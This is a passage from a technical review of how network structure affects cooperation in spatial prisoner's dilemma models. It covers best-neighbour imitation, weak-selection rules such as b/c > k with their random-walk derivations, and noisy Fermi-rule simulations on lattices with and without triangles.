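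Segovia-Martin bases his account of the collapse on this gap between growth and survival. A 3 × 3 square stops growing at b = 5/3 but could survive up to 8/3, so the toughest clusters remain stable near 5/3. He argues that the collapse happens because fewer clusters grow. Below 1.60, irregular and compact groups of many shapes expand and merge. From 1.60 on, these groups stall or break up, and he estimates that the number of effective starting points falls about a hundredfold. At 5/3 the rectangles stop growing too, and only those that have already formed remain. He therefore calls the collapse kinetic, meaning that it occurs because clusters fail to grow, not because they become unstable.

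Stray cooperators make the shortage worse. A cooperator near a half-formed cluster raises the payoffs of the defectors between them, who then resist conversion or invade. A random start on this lattice should contain about 20 fully cooperating 3 × 3 blocks. At b = 1.70, however, only 0.23 stable clusters survived per run on average, so at least three in four runs ended with none. An isolated block would survive at that temptation, so the losses must come from the disorder of the first few steps.

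The argument is convincing for b above 5/3, but the averages between 8/5 and 5/3 need a different reading. Segovia-Martin attributes the level of 0.21 at b = 1.65 to clusters that are still growing when the run ends. In this window, however, Nowak's patterns settle at about 0.30 and never stop changing. If cooperators reached 0.30 in seven runs out of ten and died out in the other three, the mean would be 0.21 and the standard deviation 0.14, as Segovia-Martin reports. On this reading, the average is low because a grid of 10,000 cells sometimes lacks a cluster that can grow. A much larger lattice would nearly always have one and would settle near 0.30, in line with Szabó and Fáth's finding that the level in this window does not depend on the initial state. The drop from 0.88 to 0.30 would then occur because defectors can spread from corners when b exceeds 8/5. The figure at b = 1.60 is hard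 to assign to either side of this threshold, because 5b equals 8 there and the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties.

For the random graph, Segovia-Martin gives a condition for completing a star. A hub with m cooperating neighbours earns m, and a neighbour that still defects earns qb if it touches q cooperators, including the hub. The defector switches to cooperation if m > qb. If it touches one cooperator besides the hub, q is 2, and a hub with three cooperating neighbours fails to convert it once b exceeds 1.5, which is roughly where cooperation on the random graph collapses. (He also says that a hub with five cooperating neighbours fails at b = 1.6, but with q = 2 the condition requires only m > 3.2.) In a random start, where half of a player's neighbours cooperate, q is often larger than 2, so many stars stop growing at lower values of b.

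A completed star cannot expand at any b above 1. The defectors around it are linked only to its outer members, who earn 1 each, and not to the hub, who earns 8. A defector linked to both the hub and an outer member would form a triangle with them, and the random graph has hardly any triangles. On the lattice, the cooperators along the side of a block are also neighbours of each other and of the cooperators behind them, so they earn 5 each. The defectors facing them will copy them at any b below 5/3.

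## Mathematical theory for weak selection: why the number of neighbours matters

Under best-neighbour imitation, even a tiny payoff advantage decides which strategy a player copies, and how cooperators fare depends on the shapes of their clusters. Mathematicians have made the most progress on the opposite extreme, weak selection, where copying is almost random and payoffs influence it only slightly. In that limit, the number of neighbours matters more than their arrangement. The theory uses the donation form of the game, so b here is the benefit a cooperator gives, not the temptation.

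The best-known result comes from Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. They used death-birth updating with w close to zero, on the grounds that a game is only one of many influences on an individual's fitness. On a network with far more than k players, they found, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k.

A cooperator with four neighbours must therefore give each of them a benefit more than four times its cost, and a cooperator with eight neighbours more than eight times. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare this with Hamilton's rule in biology, under which selection favours helping relatives if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r is their relatedness. Having few neighbours thus has a similar effect to being closely related. They also suggest an experiment with people, which David Rand and co-authors later carried out.

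### What it means for selection to favour cooperation

A finite population whose players copy one another with some randomness ends up with a single strategy, so theorists calculate how likely that strategy is to be cooperation. They place one cooperator at random among N − 1 defectors. The probability that cooperation eventually takes over is called its fixation probability, ρ_C. If payoffs had no influence, ρ_C would be 1/N, so selection favours cooperation if ρ_C is greater than 1/N. In the donation game under weak selection, a lone defector among cooperators then has a fixation probability below 1/N, so one condition determines both results.

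Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, worked out the size of the effect. On any connected network of N nodes that all have degree k, n randomly placed cooperators take over with probability

n/N + w × n(N − n)/(2N(N − 1)) × [b(N − 2k) − ck(N − 2)],

apart from terms of order w².

On a four-neighbour lattice of 10 × 10 cells with joined edges, let b = 6, c = 1 and w = 0.001, so that b/c = 6 is well above k = 4. A lone cooperator then takes over with probability 0.0108, compared with 0.0100 under random copying. If half the players start as cooperators, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.52, so nearly half of these runs still end in full defection even though selection favours cooperation. The threshold therefore marks where selection makes cooperators more likely to take over than random copying would, whereas the cooperation levels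 in the previous section measured how many cooperators live alongside defectors.

A threshold also does not give the strength of the effect. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) therefore warns against ranking networks by their critical b/c alone, using two networks of 50 nodes as an illustration.

### Where the k comes from

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule by pair approximation. This method tracks the share of cooperators, p, and how often each type of neighbouring pair occurs, and estimates every larger pattern from the pairs. Let q(C|C) be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates, and q(C|D) the probability that a defector's neighbour cooperates.

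1. A random player dies, and a cooperator and a defector next to the empty site compete to fill it. The dead player contributed the same benefit to both, so its contribution cancels. Each competitor has k − 1 other neighbours. The cooperator's payoff is b(k − 1)q(C|C) − ck and the defector's is b(k − 1)q(C|D).

2. Under weak selection p drifts slowly, because payoffs hardly affect who fills a site. The make-up of pairs settles much faster, since every replacement puts a copy next to its parent, whatever the payoffs. For a given p, it settles at q(C|C) = p + (1 − p)/(k − 1) and q(C|D) = p(k − 2)/(k − 1).

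3. Subtracting these and multiplying by k − 1 gives exactly 1. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has. With k = 4 and p = 1/2, for example, two of the cooperator's three other neighbours cooperate, and one of the defector's.

4. The cooperator therefore gains one extra benefit b and pays c to each of k neighbours. Its lead is b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k.

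To get from this local contest to the fixation probability, Ohtsuki and colleagues treated p as a quantity that drifts and fluctuates at random. For k of at least 3, its expected change per replacement is

w(k − 2)/((k − 1)N) × p(1 − p)(b − ck).

The sign is the same at every p, so whether selection favours cooperators does not depend on how common they are. A separate exact calculation for the ring with k = 2 also gave the condition b/c > 2.

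Ohtsuki and Nowak turned the same approach into a change of payoffs. They showed that average shares on a regular network approximately follow the replicator equation for a well-mixed population, provided one corrects the payoffs for local competition. For death-birth updating, as *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* sets out, the correction to the payoff a(ij) of strategy i against strategy j is

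[(k + 1)a(ii) + a(ij) − a(ji) − (k + 1)a(jj)]/((k + 1)(k − 2)).

In the donation game, a cooperator facing a defector gains m = [kb − (k + 2)c]/((k + 1)(k − 2)) and the defector loses the same amount. With k = 4, b = 6 and c = 1, m is 1.8:

| Payoff to | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, original game | 5 | −1 |
| Defector, original game | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperator, corrected for the network | 5 | 0.8 |
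| Defector, corrected for the network | 4.2 | 0 |

When m exceeds c, cooperation has a higher payoff than defection against either opponent in the corrected game, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. This is again the condition b/c > k.

### Two other copying rules

The result depends heavily on death-birth updating. Under the rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues call imitation, a random player either keeps its strategy or adopts a neighbour's, each with a probability proportional to fitness. This rule is similar to best-neighbour imitation, but noisy. Because the player's own payoff now counts, defectors at the edge of a cluster, who earn more than the cooperators there, are slower to change, and the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. The same condition follows from the death-birth rule if each player is linked to itself, because the loop has two ends and so adds two to the number of links.

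Under pairwise comparison, a player compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour, as in the Fermi and replicator rules. The cooperator and the defector who compete are now neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has among its own, but the defector also has the competing cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits on average, and only the cooperator pays the costs, so its payoff is lower by ck however large b is.

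Ohtsuki and colleagues made this argument for birth-death updating, in which a player chosen in proportion to fitness replaces a random neighbour with a copy of itself. Their formal condition reduces to −3kc > 0, which no positive cost satisfies. Ohtsuki and Nowak found that pairwise comparison leads to the same replicator equation as birth-death updating, as *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) recounts. On regular networks with equally strong links, weak selection therefore never favours cooperation under either rule.

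### Finite networks and networks with triangles

Pair approximation assumes an infinite population, equal degrees and no triangles, according to *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026). Few lattices meet these assumptions. The eight-neighbour lattice, the hexagonal lattice and the rings with k of 4 or more all have triangles. Ohtsuki and colleagues themselves expected some discrepancy on networks with loops. The method's numerical failures on lattices are discussed further with the rewiring simulations.

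The rule nevertheless survives in an exact form. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007) derived a finite-population condition for networks that look the same from every node, such as a lattice with joined edges. Rewiring destroys that symmetry even if it preserves every degree, so their result does not cover rewired lattices. Chen's proof does, because it needs only equal degrees. Setting the square bracket in his formula above zero gives

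b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

for death-birth updating. His condition for imitation works out as b/c > [(k + 2)(N − 1) − k]/(N − 2k − 2).

| Degree k | Death-birth, N = 100 | Death-birth, N = 10,000 | Imitation, N = 100 | Imitation, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.00 | 6.56 | 6.01 |
| 6 | 6.68 | 6.01 | 9.14 | 8.01 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.01 | 11.98 | 10.02 |

If the number of neighbours k is at least half the population size N, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation under death-birth updating. A well-mixed population, in which all individuals are neighbours, is the extreme case.

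The finite-size correction also explains why b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient in the original simulations. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran a million trials for each setting with w = 0.01, on networks of 100 and 500 nodes, and the observed threshold was closer to k on the larger networks. For regular networks with k = 10, the exact threshold is 12.25 at N = 100 and 10.38 at N = 500.

### Tracing strategies back by random walks

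*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that works for any network, including those with unequal degrees. The method traces the copying process backwards, from each player to the neighbour it copied, then to the one of its own neighbours which that player had copied, and so on. When payoffs have no influence, this line of ancestors is a random walk. If the lines of two players meet, both players inherited their strategy from the same ancestor and therefore have the same strategy.

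Let τ(ij) be the mean time until random walks from nodes i and j meet, counting one step by one walker as a unit of time. It is zero if i and j are the same node, and otherwise

τ(ij) = 1 + ½ Σ [p(il)τ(lj) + p(jl)τ(il)],

where the sum runs over all nodes l and p(il) is the probability of stepping from i to l. A network of 100 nodes gives 4,950 such equations, one for each pair, which a computer can solve exactly. Next, let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for walkers who start at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. A shorter meeting time means that the two players share a strategy for longer.

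Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes for empty sites with players two steps away. Compared with such a competitor, it pays the cost for an extra time proportional to t₂. It also has cooperating neighbours for longer, by an amount proportional to t₃ − t₁, because its competitor's neighbours are three steps away from it. Selection favours cooperation if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, so when t₃ is greater than t₁ the threshold is

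(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

For regular networks one can find these times without solving the equations. Suppose that two walkers start at the same node and walk independently until they meet again. Allen and colleagues show that this takes N units of time on average if all degrees are equal, whatever the links. They also show that lengthening the starting walk by one step changes the average meeting time by −1, plus N times the probability that the walk before lengthening ended where it began. A walk of no steps is certain to end where it began. A walk of one step cannot do so, and a walk of two steps does so with probability 1/k, by going to a neighbour and straight back. Hence

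t₁ = N − 1

t₂ = N − 2

t₃ = N + N/k − 3.

With N = 100 and k = 4 these are 99, 98 and 122, and the threshold is 98/23, or 4.26, as before.

A walk around a triangle returns to its start in three steps, so clustering first affects t₄, which is not part of the condition. Loops of four links first affect an even later term. A method that ignores triangles therefore gives the right answer even for lattices with many triangles.

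The same times also give an exact result for pairwise comparison. The competitors are then immediate neighbours, and the condition given by Wang and colleagues becomes b(t₂ − t₁) > ct₁. On a regular network t₂ − t₁ is −1, so the left side is negative and the right side is positive, and the condition fails for every positive benefit and cost.

### What rewiring changes in this limit

Degree-preserving rewiring changes neither N nor k, so it does not change the threshold. A 10 × 10 four-neighbour lattice, a ring of 100 nodes with k = 4 and a random regular graph of the same size and degree all have a threshold of 4.26 under death-birth updating, despite their differences in clustering and path length. Chen's formula also implies that the whole first-order effect of selection on the fixation probability is the same on all three.

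The equality holds only for games between two players at a time, on a connected network where cooperators start out scattered at random. In the public goods game, where everyone in a neighbourhood contributes to a common pot, Wang and colleagues report that the exact threshold does depend on the clustering coefficient.

Ordinary Watts-Strogatz rewiring also makes degrees unequal, which can change the threshold. Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed replacing k with the average degree. Allen and colleagues tested this on 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 nodes, including small-world networks. In 71 per cent of the networks, selection favoured cooperation if the benefit was large enough, and the threshold in these networks was always higher than the average degree. The average degree of a random player's neighbour is a better but still rough approximation. It exceeds the plain average because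 well-connected players are neighbours of many others.

This suggests a modest effect for small-world networks. If k = 8 and the degrees of neighbours are roughly independent, the average degree of a neighbour is 8 plus the variance of the degrees divided by 8. With the spread of degrees given earlier for Watts-Strogatz networks, that is about 8.1 at p = 0.1 and 8.5 at p = 1. Rewiring would therefore raise the threshold by about 1 per cent in the small-world range and 6 per cent at the random end. The increase comes from the unequal degrees rather than the shortcuts, since swapping the ends of links adds shortcuts without changing any degrees or raising the threshold.

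More extreme differences in the number of neighbours can have a much larger effect. In a star, where all other players are linked only to a central hub, t₃ equals t₁, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Joining two large stars by their hubs lowers the threshold to 2.5. Allen and colleagues also found six-node networks with identical lists of degrees but different thresholds, so the degrees alone do not determine the threshold.

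These figures apply when players average their payoffs over their neighbours. On a regular network, summing the payoffs instead only rescales w, but when degrees are unequal, summing changes the threshold. A cooperating hub then incurs the cost of cooperating once for each neighbour. *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations* (2025) identifies this burden as an obstacle to cooperation and finds that cooperators do better if they choose which neighbours to help. The burden is absent from the simplified game, where S = 0, so cooperating with a defector has no cost.

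Like unequal degrees, unequal link strengths change the threshold, but often in the cooperators' favour. Suppose that every player in a large network has eight neighbours and one link is as strong as the other seven together. The formula of Allen and colleagues then gives a threshold of 3.5 instead of 8. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, call the corresponding measure the effective degree. With suitable weights, selection can favour cooperation even under birth-death updating. Chowdhury (2026), in *The resource cost of cooperative invasion*, showed this for six players in a chain at b/c = 1 + ε, for any small positive ε. The strongest link must then outweigh the weakest by a factor of at least about 656/ε², so the result is more a proof that this can happen than a model of ordinary contacts.

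### How far the theory reaches beyond weak selection

The formulas still work when selection is somewhat stronger. Allen and colleagues' thresholds remained accurate in simulations on four networks of 100 nodes, one of them a small world, with a cost of cooperation equal to 2.5 per cent of fitness. Chen (2020), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, proved that shares follow a replicator equation when w is small but much larger than 1/N, so that selection outweighs chance in a large population. His proof covers many networks with unequal degrees, but it does not establish Ohtsuki and Nowak's conjecture that the average degree can replace k in the equation.

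Beyond weak selection, exact answers are hard to obtain. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient general method exists for arbitrary selection strength unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Recent work has mostly widened the range of games instead. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) applies random walks to games that change over time, and *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) applies them to players who compare themselves with others. Wang and colleagues describe strong selection as something theorists are still attempting to analyse. Even under weak selection, the largest network they know of that has been solved using meeting times has about 5,000 nodes, while a laptop can simulate one with 160,000.

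Their own simulations show how the dynamics change with the strength of selection, β. They used a 100 × 100 lattice with death-birth updating, R = 1, T = 1.7 and S = P = 0, and set fitness to exp(βπ). At β = 0.01 the pattern resembled random copying, and one strategy soon took over. At β = 0.1 cooperators and defectors persisted together. A fixation probability is of little use in the second case, because the quantity of interest is the cooperation level.

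Tightly knit communities can help cooperation take over when selection is strong but hinder it when selection is weak. *Community structure benefits the fixation of cooperation under strong selection* (2014) found this by comparing a scientific collaboration network of 379 people with randomized versions of it.

Under strong selection, payoffs help determine how cooperators and defectors are arranged, whereas under weak selection random copying produces the arrangement. On a straight front between the two, each cooperator has two more cooperating neighbours than the defector it faces. Under best-neighbour imitation, cooperators advance if b/c exceeds k/2 on all three lattices considered earlier. Under weak selection, neighbouring cooperators and defectors have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average, so pairwise comparison never helps cooperators. The weak-selection result therefore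 does not rule out cooperation under the Fermi rule at low noise, where payoffs can build and maintain clusters. Rewiring, which has no effect under weak selection, can also matter under best-neighbour imitation. Segovia-Martin compared a lattice and a random regular graph of the same size and degree, and at a temptation of 1.5 in the simplified game, most players cooperated on the lattice but few did on the random graph.

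## Lattices with noisy copying: degree, triangles and extinction thresholds

A middle range lies between best-neighbour imitation and weak selection, where payoffs matter but players make mistakes. Physicists usually study it with the Fermi rule, under which a player sometimes copies a neighbour who has earned less. No exact theory covers this range, so the evidence comes from simulations. Unless otherwise stated, the simulations below use the simplified game without self-play, add up payoffs over all neighbours and let one player revise at a time. As before, b is the temptation.

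### Extinction as a phase transition

Much of this work builds on Szabó and Tőke (1998). *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* reports simulations on lattices of up to 1,000 × 1,000 cells, in which players also played against themselves. At a given noise level K, there were two thresholds for b. Cooperators took over the whole lattice below the lower threshold and died out above the upper one. In between, they coexisted with defectors, and their share of the lattice did not depend on the starting pattern. With four neighbours and K = 0.5, the thresholds were b = 1.27 and b = 1.66. With K = 0.1, the upper threshold was b = 1.85.

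Noise makes full cooperation possible here. At low temptations, best-neighbour imitation can leave small groups of defectors permanently stuck in place, whereas noisy copying makes them wander. Once a neighbour has copied a lone defector, the two lower each other's payoff, and if b is below 4/3, one of them soon turns back into a cooperator. If that is the original defector, the lone defector is now one cell away from where it started. Wandering groups collide and merge, and some vanish by chance, until none remain.

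Near the upper threshold, cooperators live in scattered colonies surrounded by defectors. Szabó and Tőke observed these colonies move, change shape, merge, split in two or disappear. Cooperation lasts only if colonies multiply fast enough to replace those that vanish. Similarly, an epidemic persists only if infected people pass on the disease fast enough to make up for recoveries, and once the last case has recovered, nobody is left to spread it. Physicists call the change from survival to extinction a phase transition, and they group this one with many others under the name directed percolation.

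All members of the group follow the same law close to the threshold b_c. On a two-dimensional lattice the cooperation level is proportional to

(b_c − b)^β, with β ≈ 0.58.

Szabó and Tőke measured β as 0.56 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 at K = 0.5. Because the exponent is below 1, cooperation falls more steeply as it approaches zero. Halving the remaining distance to the threshold lowers cooperation by only about a third, so it can still be high shortly before cooperators die out.

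The time a lattice needs to settle also grows without limit near the threshold, b_c. According to the exponents in Szabó and Fáth's review, settling takes about 20 times longer when the system is ten times closer to b_c. They reported in 2007 that accurately measuring a cooperation level near 0.01 could take a desktop computer several weeks. A small lattice or a short run can therefore give the wrong threshold, since cooperators may die out by chance below it or survive for a long time above it.

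Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, tested the law on hexagonal lattices of up to 4,096 × 4,096 players. They placed a single cooperator among defectors and recorded how long its descendants lasted, in about 460 million runs. Directed percolation predicts that, at the threshold, the share of surviving runs falls with time t as t^(−0.4505). They measured a decay exponent of 0.44 ± 0.01. With the temptation fixed at T = 1.1, they varied S and found the threshold at S = 0.0375. This value is slightly inside the snowdrift game, so at their noise level cooperators in the simplified game, where S = 0, would die out at b = 1.1.

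### Why the square lattice needs some noise

Cooperators on the four-neighbour square lattice die out at a much lower b without self-play. Szabó and Fáth give an extinction threshold of b = 1.0728 at K = 0.4, compared with the 1.66 that Szabó and Tőke found with self-play at K = 0.5. Without self-play, the threshold for full cooperation is b = 0.952, which is outside the prisoner's dilemma range.

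A few payoffs explain most of this gap. A cooperator at the edge of a cluster has at most three cooperating neighbours, so it earns at most 3. A defector in a notch of the cluster can also have three and earn 3b, which is more than 3 whenever b is above 1. With self-play, the cooperator can earn up to 4, and the defector needs b above 4/3 to beat that. Thresholds from models with and without self-play are therefore not comparable, even on the same lattice with the same copying rule.

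Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, mapped how the threshold depends on noise, using lattices 400 to 2,000 cells wide. On the four-neighbour lattice, the threshold peaks at about 1.08 when K ≈ 0.32 and falls towards 1 as K goes to zero or infinity. Cooperators therefore survive a given temptation only within a range of noise levels. At b = 1.03, Szabó and Fáth put this range between K = 0.084 and K = 1.151.

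Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, explain the peak by comparing average payoffs with the highest ones. Along the boundary between the two strategies, cooperators have a higher average payoff than defectors, but the highest individual payoff goes to a defector with three cooperating neighbours. When there is almost no noise, players act on every difference in payoff, however small, so they copy this defector.

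Under the Fermi formula, moderate noise affects copying more when the payoff difference is small. With b = 1.03, the defector in the notch earns 3.09, which is 0.09 more than a cooperator who earns 3. An edge cooperator who earns 3 gets 1.97 more than a defector with one cooperating neighbour.

| Noise level K | Chance of copying the defector (lead 0.09) | Chance of copying the cooperator (lead 1.97) |
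|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |
| 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

At K = 0.32, the defector's narrow payoff lead has little effect on which strategy is copied, while the cooperator's wide lead almost always decides it. At K = 0.01 both leads decide it, and at K = 10 neither does.

### Four neighbours, with and without triangles

On some lattices, cooperation can persist without any noise in copying. Szabó and colleagues compared three two-dimensional lattices on which every player has four neighbours, so that differences in degree could not affect the result. The first was the square lattice, which has no triangles. The second was made up of groups of four players, each linked to the other three in the group and to one player in an adjacent group. The third was the kagome lattice, in which every player belongs to two triangles that share no other player.

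On the kagome lattice, the threshold is highest without noise, at b = 3/2, and falls steadily as K rises. The lattice of four-player groups has even more triangles, yet Szabó and colleagues found its thresholds almost identical to those of the square lattice. Cooperators on this lattice also die out as noise vanishes. The clustering coefficient alone therefore does not determine whether cooperation survives. Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperators survive at low noise only if overlapping triangles form an unbroken chain across the whole network.

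The way cooperation spreads on the kagome lattice supports this. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, described the process for networks whose triangles overlap at single players:

1. Three cooperators fill one triangle, and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2. It also belongs to a second triangle, in which the other two players defect and earn b each.
2. One of these two defectors copies the cooperator, since 2 is more than b. The new cooperator has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, so it is likely to return to defection at one of its next revisions.
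3. If the remaining defector revises first, it has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b. The cooperator in the shared corner now has three and earns 3. The defector tends to copy this cooperator if 3 > 2b, or b < 3/2.
4. The second triangle now holds three cooperators. The two new ones earn 2 each, the defectors next to them earn b, and at low noise the triangle is stable. Both new cooperators are corners of further triangles, where the process can start again.

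The two converts in the second triangle can support each other because they are neighbours. In the lattice of four-player groups, cooperation cannot easily cross the single link between groups because the first convert lacks this support. Suppose that all members of one group cooperate and that a defector in the next group copies the cooperator it is linked to. The convert earns 1, while the other three members of its own group each earn b from exploiting it. These three have no link to the first group, so the convert is the only cooperator they could copy, and it earns less than they do.

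Even where triangles are connected, growth stops when two branches of cooperating triangles meet, because a defector at the meeting point can exploit cooperating neighbours in both of its triangles at once. On the kagome lattice the triangles form closed rings of six, so branches meet often. A random start also contains many separate triangles of cooperators, whose branches block one another as they spread. Cooperators therefore coexist with defectors instead of taking over.

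Other attempts to summarize the effect of triangles in one number have the same problem. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) reports an optimal noise level on the square lattice and none on the hexagonal lattice, which agrees with the earlier results, but it attributes the difference to whether the clustering coefficient is zero. However, the four-player groups have a coefficient of 1/2 and still behave like the square lattice. Morita (2008), in *Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks*, derived a formula in which clustering reduces the effective number of neighbours from k to k − C(k − 1). The effective number is 3 for the kagome lattice and 2.5 for the four-player groups. If fewer neighbours helped cooperators, they should do better in the groups than on the kagome lattice, but at low noise they do much worse.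 The formula also assumes birth-death updating, under which cooperators in Morita's model never survive a prisoner's dilemma, so it offers little guidance here.

Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, examined several families of networks and also concluded that cooperation has no simple relation to clustering. Their results depended strongly on the initial share of cooperators, whether copying was deterministic or chance-based. Simulations with the Fermi rule on large lattices show no such dependence once the system has settled.

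### Random graphs with four neighbours

If triangles matter because they are linked to one another, their effect should not depend on whether they lie on a flat surface. Vukov and colleagues tested this on two random networks, again with four neighbours per player and between 40,000 and 4 million players. One was an ordinary random regular graph, which has hardly any triangles. The other consisted of triangles joined at random by their corners, so that each player belonged to two of them, as on the kagome lattice.

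| Network with k = 4 | C | Threshold as K approaches 0 | Effect of noise on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0 | 1 | Highest at K ≈ 0.32 |
| Lattice of four-player groups | 1/2 | 1 | Nearly the same as on the square lattice |
| Random regular graph | ≈ 0 | 1 | Highest at K ≈ 0.37 |
| Kagome lattice | 1/3 | 3/2 | Falls as K rises |
| Random network of triangles | 1/3 | 3/2 | Falls as K rises |

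At low noise, cooperators withstood the highest temptation on the random network of triangles. Above K ≈ 0.4, they did so on the random regular graph without triangles. Vukov and colleagues conclude that triangles help when players rarely make mistakes, and that avoiding loops of any length helps when mistakes are common. They attribute this to the blocking described above. On the square lattice too, a tree of cooperators grows until its branches meet around a defector, who can then exploit several cooperators. In a large random graph most loops are long, so branches meet less often.

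The square lattice and the random regular graph have similar degree and clustering, as do the kagome lattice and the random network of triangles. In both pairs, cooperation survived at higher temptation on the random network. Segovia-Martin found the opposite with eight neighbours, but that does not contradict these results, because his random graph had almost none of the lattice's triangles and his players used best-neighbour imitation.

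Cooperation also declines more gradually on the random regular graph than on a lattice, where most of the loss comes close to the threshold. On the random graph, the cooperation level is proportional to b_c − b, the distance to the threshold.

Approximate theory is inaccurate in this range. Pair approximation, the method behind the original b/c > k rule, predicts a threshold of b = 2 on the square lattice as noise vanishes, but simulations give b = 1. For the random regular graph, Vukov and colleagues had to track all possible arrangements of 11 connected players before their calculation showed cooperators dying out in that limit. Calculations with five and eight players gave the wrong answer.

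### A high threshold does not mean many cooperators

The network on which cooperators survive the highest temptation may not have the most cooperators at lower temptations. Wu and Holme compared the kagome lattice with the eight-neighbour square lattice at K = 0.01. Cooperators died out at b ≈ 1.5 on the kagome lattice and at b ≈ 1.2 on the square lattice, but at low temptations the square lattice had more cooperators.

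On the kagome lattice at this noise level, the share of cooperators hardly changes with b until it drops to zero. Wu and Holme attributed this plateau to isolated groups of five cooperators, each forming two triangles that share a corner. The corner player has four cooperating neighbours, and the group survives if b is below 3/2 and no other cooperators are close by. Eight defectors border each group. The 14 players in the next ring may each be shared with another group, so they count half. The expected share of cooperators is then 5/(5 + 8 + 7), or 0.25, and the simulations gave 0.256.

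A little noise can raise the cooperation level even though it lowers the threshold. On the kagome lattice with b = 1.04, Wu and Holme found the most cooperators at an intermediate K, as on the four-neighbour lattice. For somewhat higher temptations, the kagome and eight-neighbour lattices both had two favourable noise levels, zero and an intermediate one. Zero noise was clearly best only at still higher temptations. Szabó and colleagues stated that noise merely harms cooperators on networks of connected triangles, which is thus correct for the threshold but not always for the cooperation level.

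The order in which players act also affects cooperation. Wu and Holme ran a second version in which the chosen player tries to impose its strategy on a random neighbour instead of copying that neighbour. Cooperators were fewer and died out at lower temptations. The direction of copying mattered only because every player had exactly one turn per round, in random order. A player could copy only once per round in the first version, but several neighbours could impose a strategy on it in the second. If every player were drawn independently, the two versions would be the same process on these lattices, because each pair would come up equally often in either role.

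### From three neighbours to 24

On a square grid, going from four neighbours to eight also raises the clustering coefficient from 0 to 3/7, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of degree. Lattices of other shapes help separate the effects of degree and clustering. The following results are for the limit as noise approaches zero, except the eight-neighbour figure, which is for K = 0.01.

| Lattice | k | C | Outcome for cooperators at b above 1 |
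|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb network | 3 | 0 | Die out |
| Four-neighbour square | 4 | 0 | Die out |
| Kagome | 4 | 1/3 | Survive up to b = 3/2 |
| Cubic (three-dimensional) | 6 | 0 | Die out |
| Hexagonal | 6 | 2/5 | Survive at low b |
| Eight-neighbour square | 8 | 3/7 | Survive up to b ≈ 1.2 |

Without noise, cooperation survives on the hexagonal lattice, which has triangles, but not on the cubic lattice, although players have six neighbours on both. It also dies out on the honeycomb network, even though players there have only three neighbours. Survival at very low noise therefore depends on whether the lattice has triangles. Among the lattices where cooperators survive, the extinction threshold is lower with eight neighbours than with four, although the eight-neighbour lattice is more clustered. Part of this difference may arise because triangles on the eight-neighbour lattice share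 whole links, not only single players.

Two networks fit the triangle rule poorly. Szabó and colleagues list the body-centred cubic lattice, with eight neighbours, among those where connected triangles sustain cooperation. But this lattice contains no triangles, because its sites are the corners and centres of cubes, and links join only corners to centres. If cooperators survive there, some other feature must be able to replace triangles. The ring with k = 4 has connected triangles throughout, but cooperators and defectors do not coexist on it. At a fixed noise level, the outcome jumps from full cooperation to full defection as b rises. This matters for small-world studies because they often start from a ring. On a ring where each site has only two neighbours, cooperators always lose, because where the two strategies meet, a cooperator earns at most 1 and a defector at least b.

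Larger neighbourhoods eventually harm cooperators, whatever the clustering. Szabó and Szolnoki (2008), in *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players*, compared square lattices with 4, 8 and 24 neighbours (24 being all the other cells in a 5 × 5 box). They divided payoffs by the number of neighbours, so that a given K meant the same noise relative to the payoffs on every lattice. With b = 1.05 and K = 0.1, cooperation was highest with eight neighbours, lower with four, and zero with 24. Counting linked pairs in the 5 × 5 box gives a clustering coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.43 for the eight-neighbour lattice, so a lack of triangles does not explain the loss of cooperation between 8 and 24 neighbours.

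Szabó and Szolnoki attribute the gain between four and eight neighbours to the triangles. The gain depends on leaving out self-play. In Szabó and Tőke's model, which includes self-play, the extinction threshold was above 1.6 with four neighbours and below 1.4 with eight, at every noise level they tried. The extra point from self-play makes up a fifth of a fully surrounded cooperator's payoff on the four-neighbour lattice but only a ninth on the eight-neighbour lattice. Self-play also removes the four-neighbour lattice's weakness at low noise.

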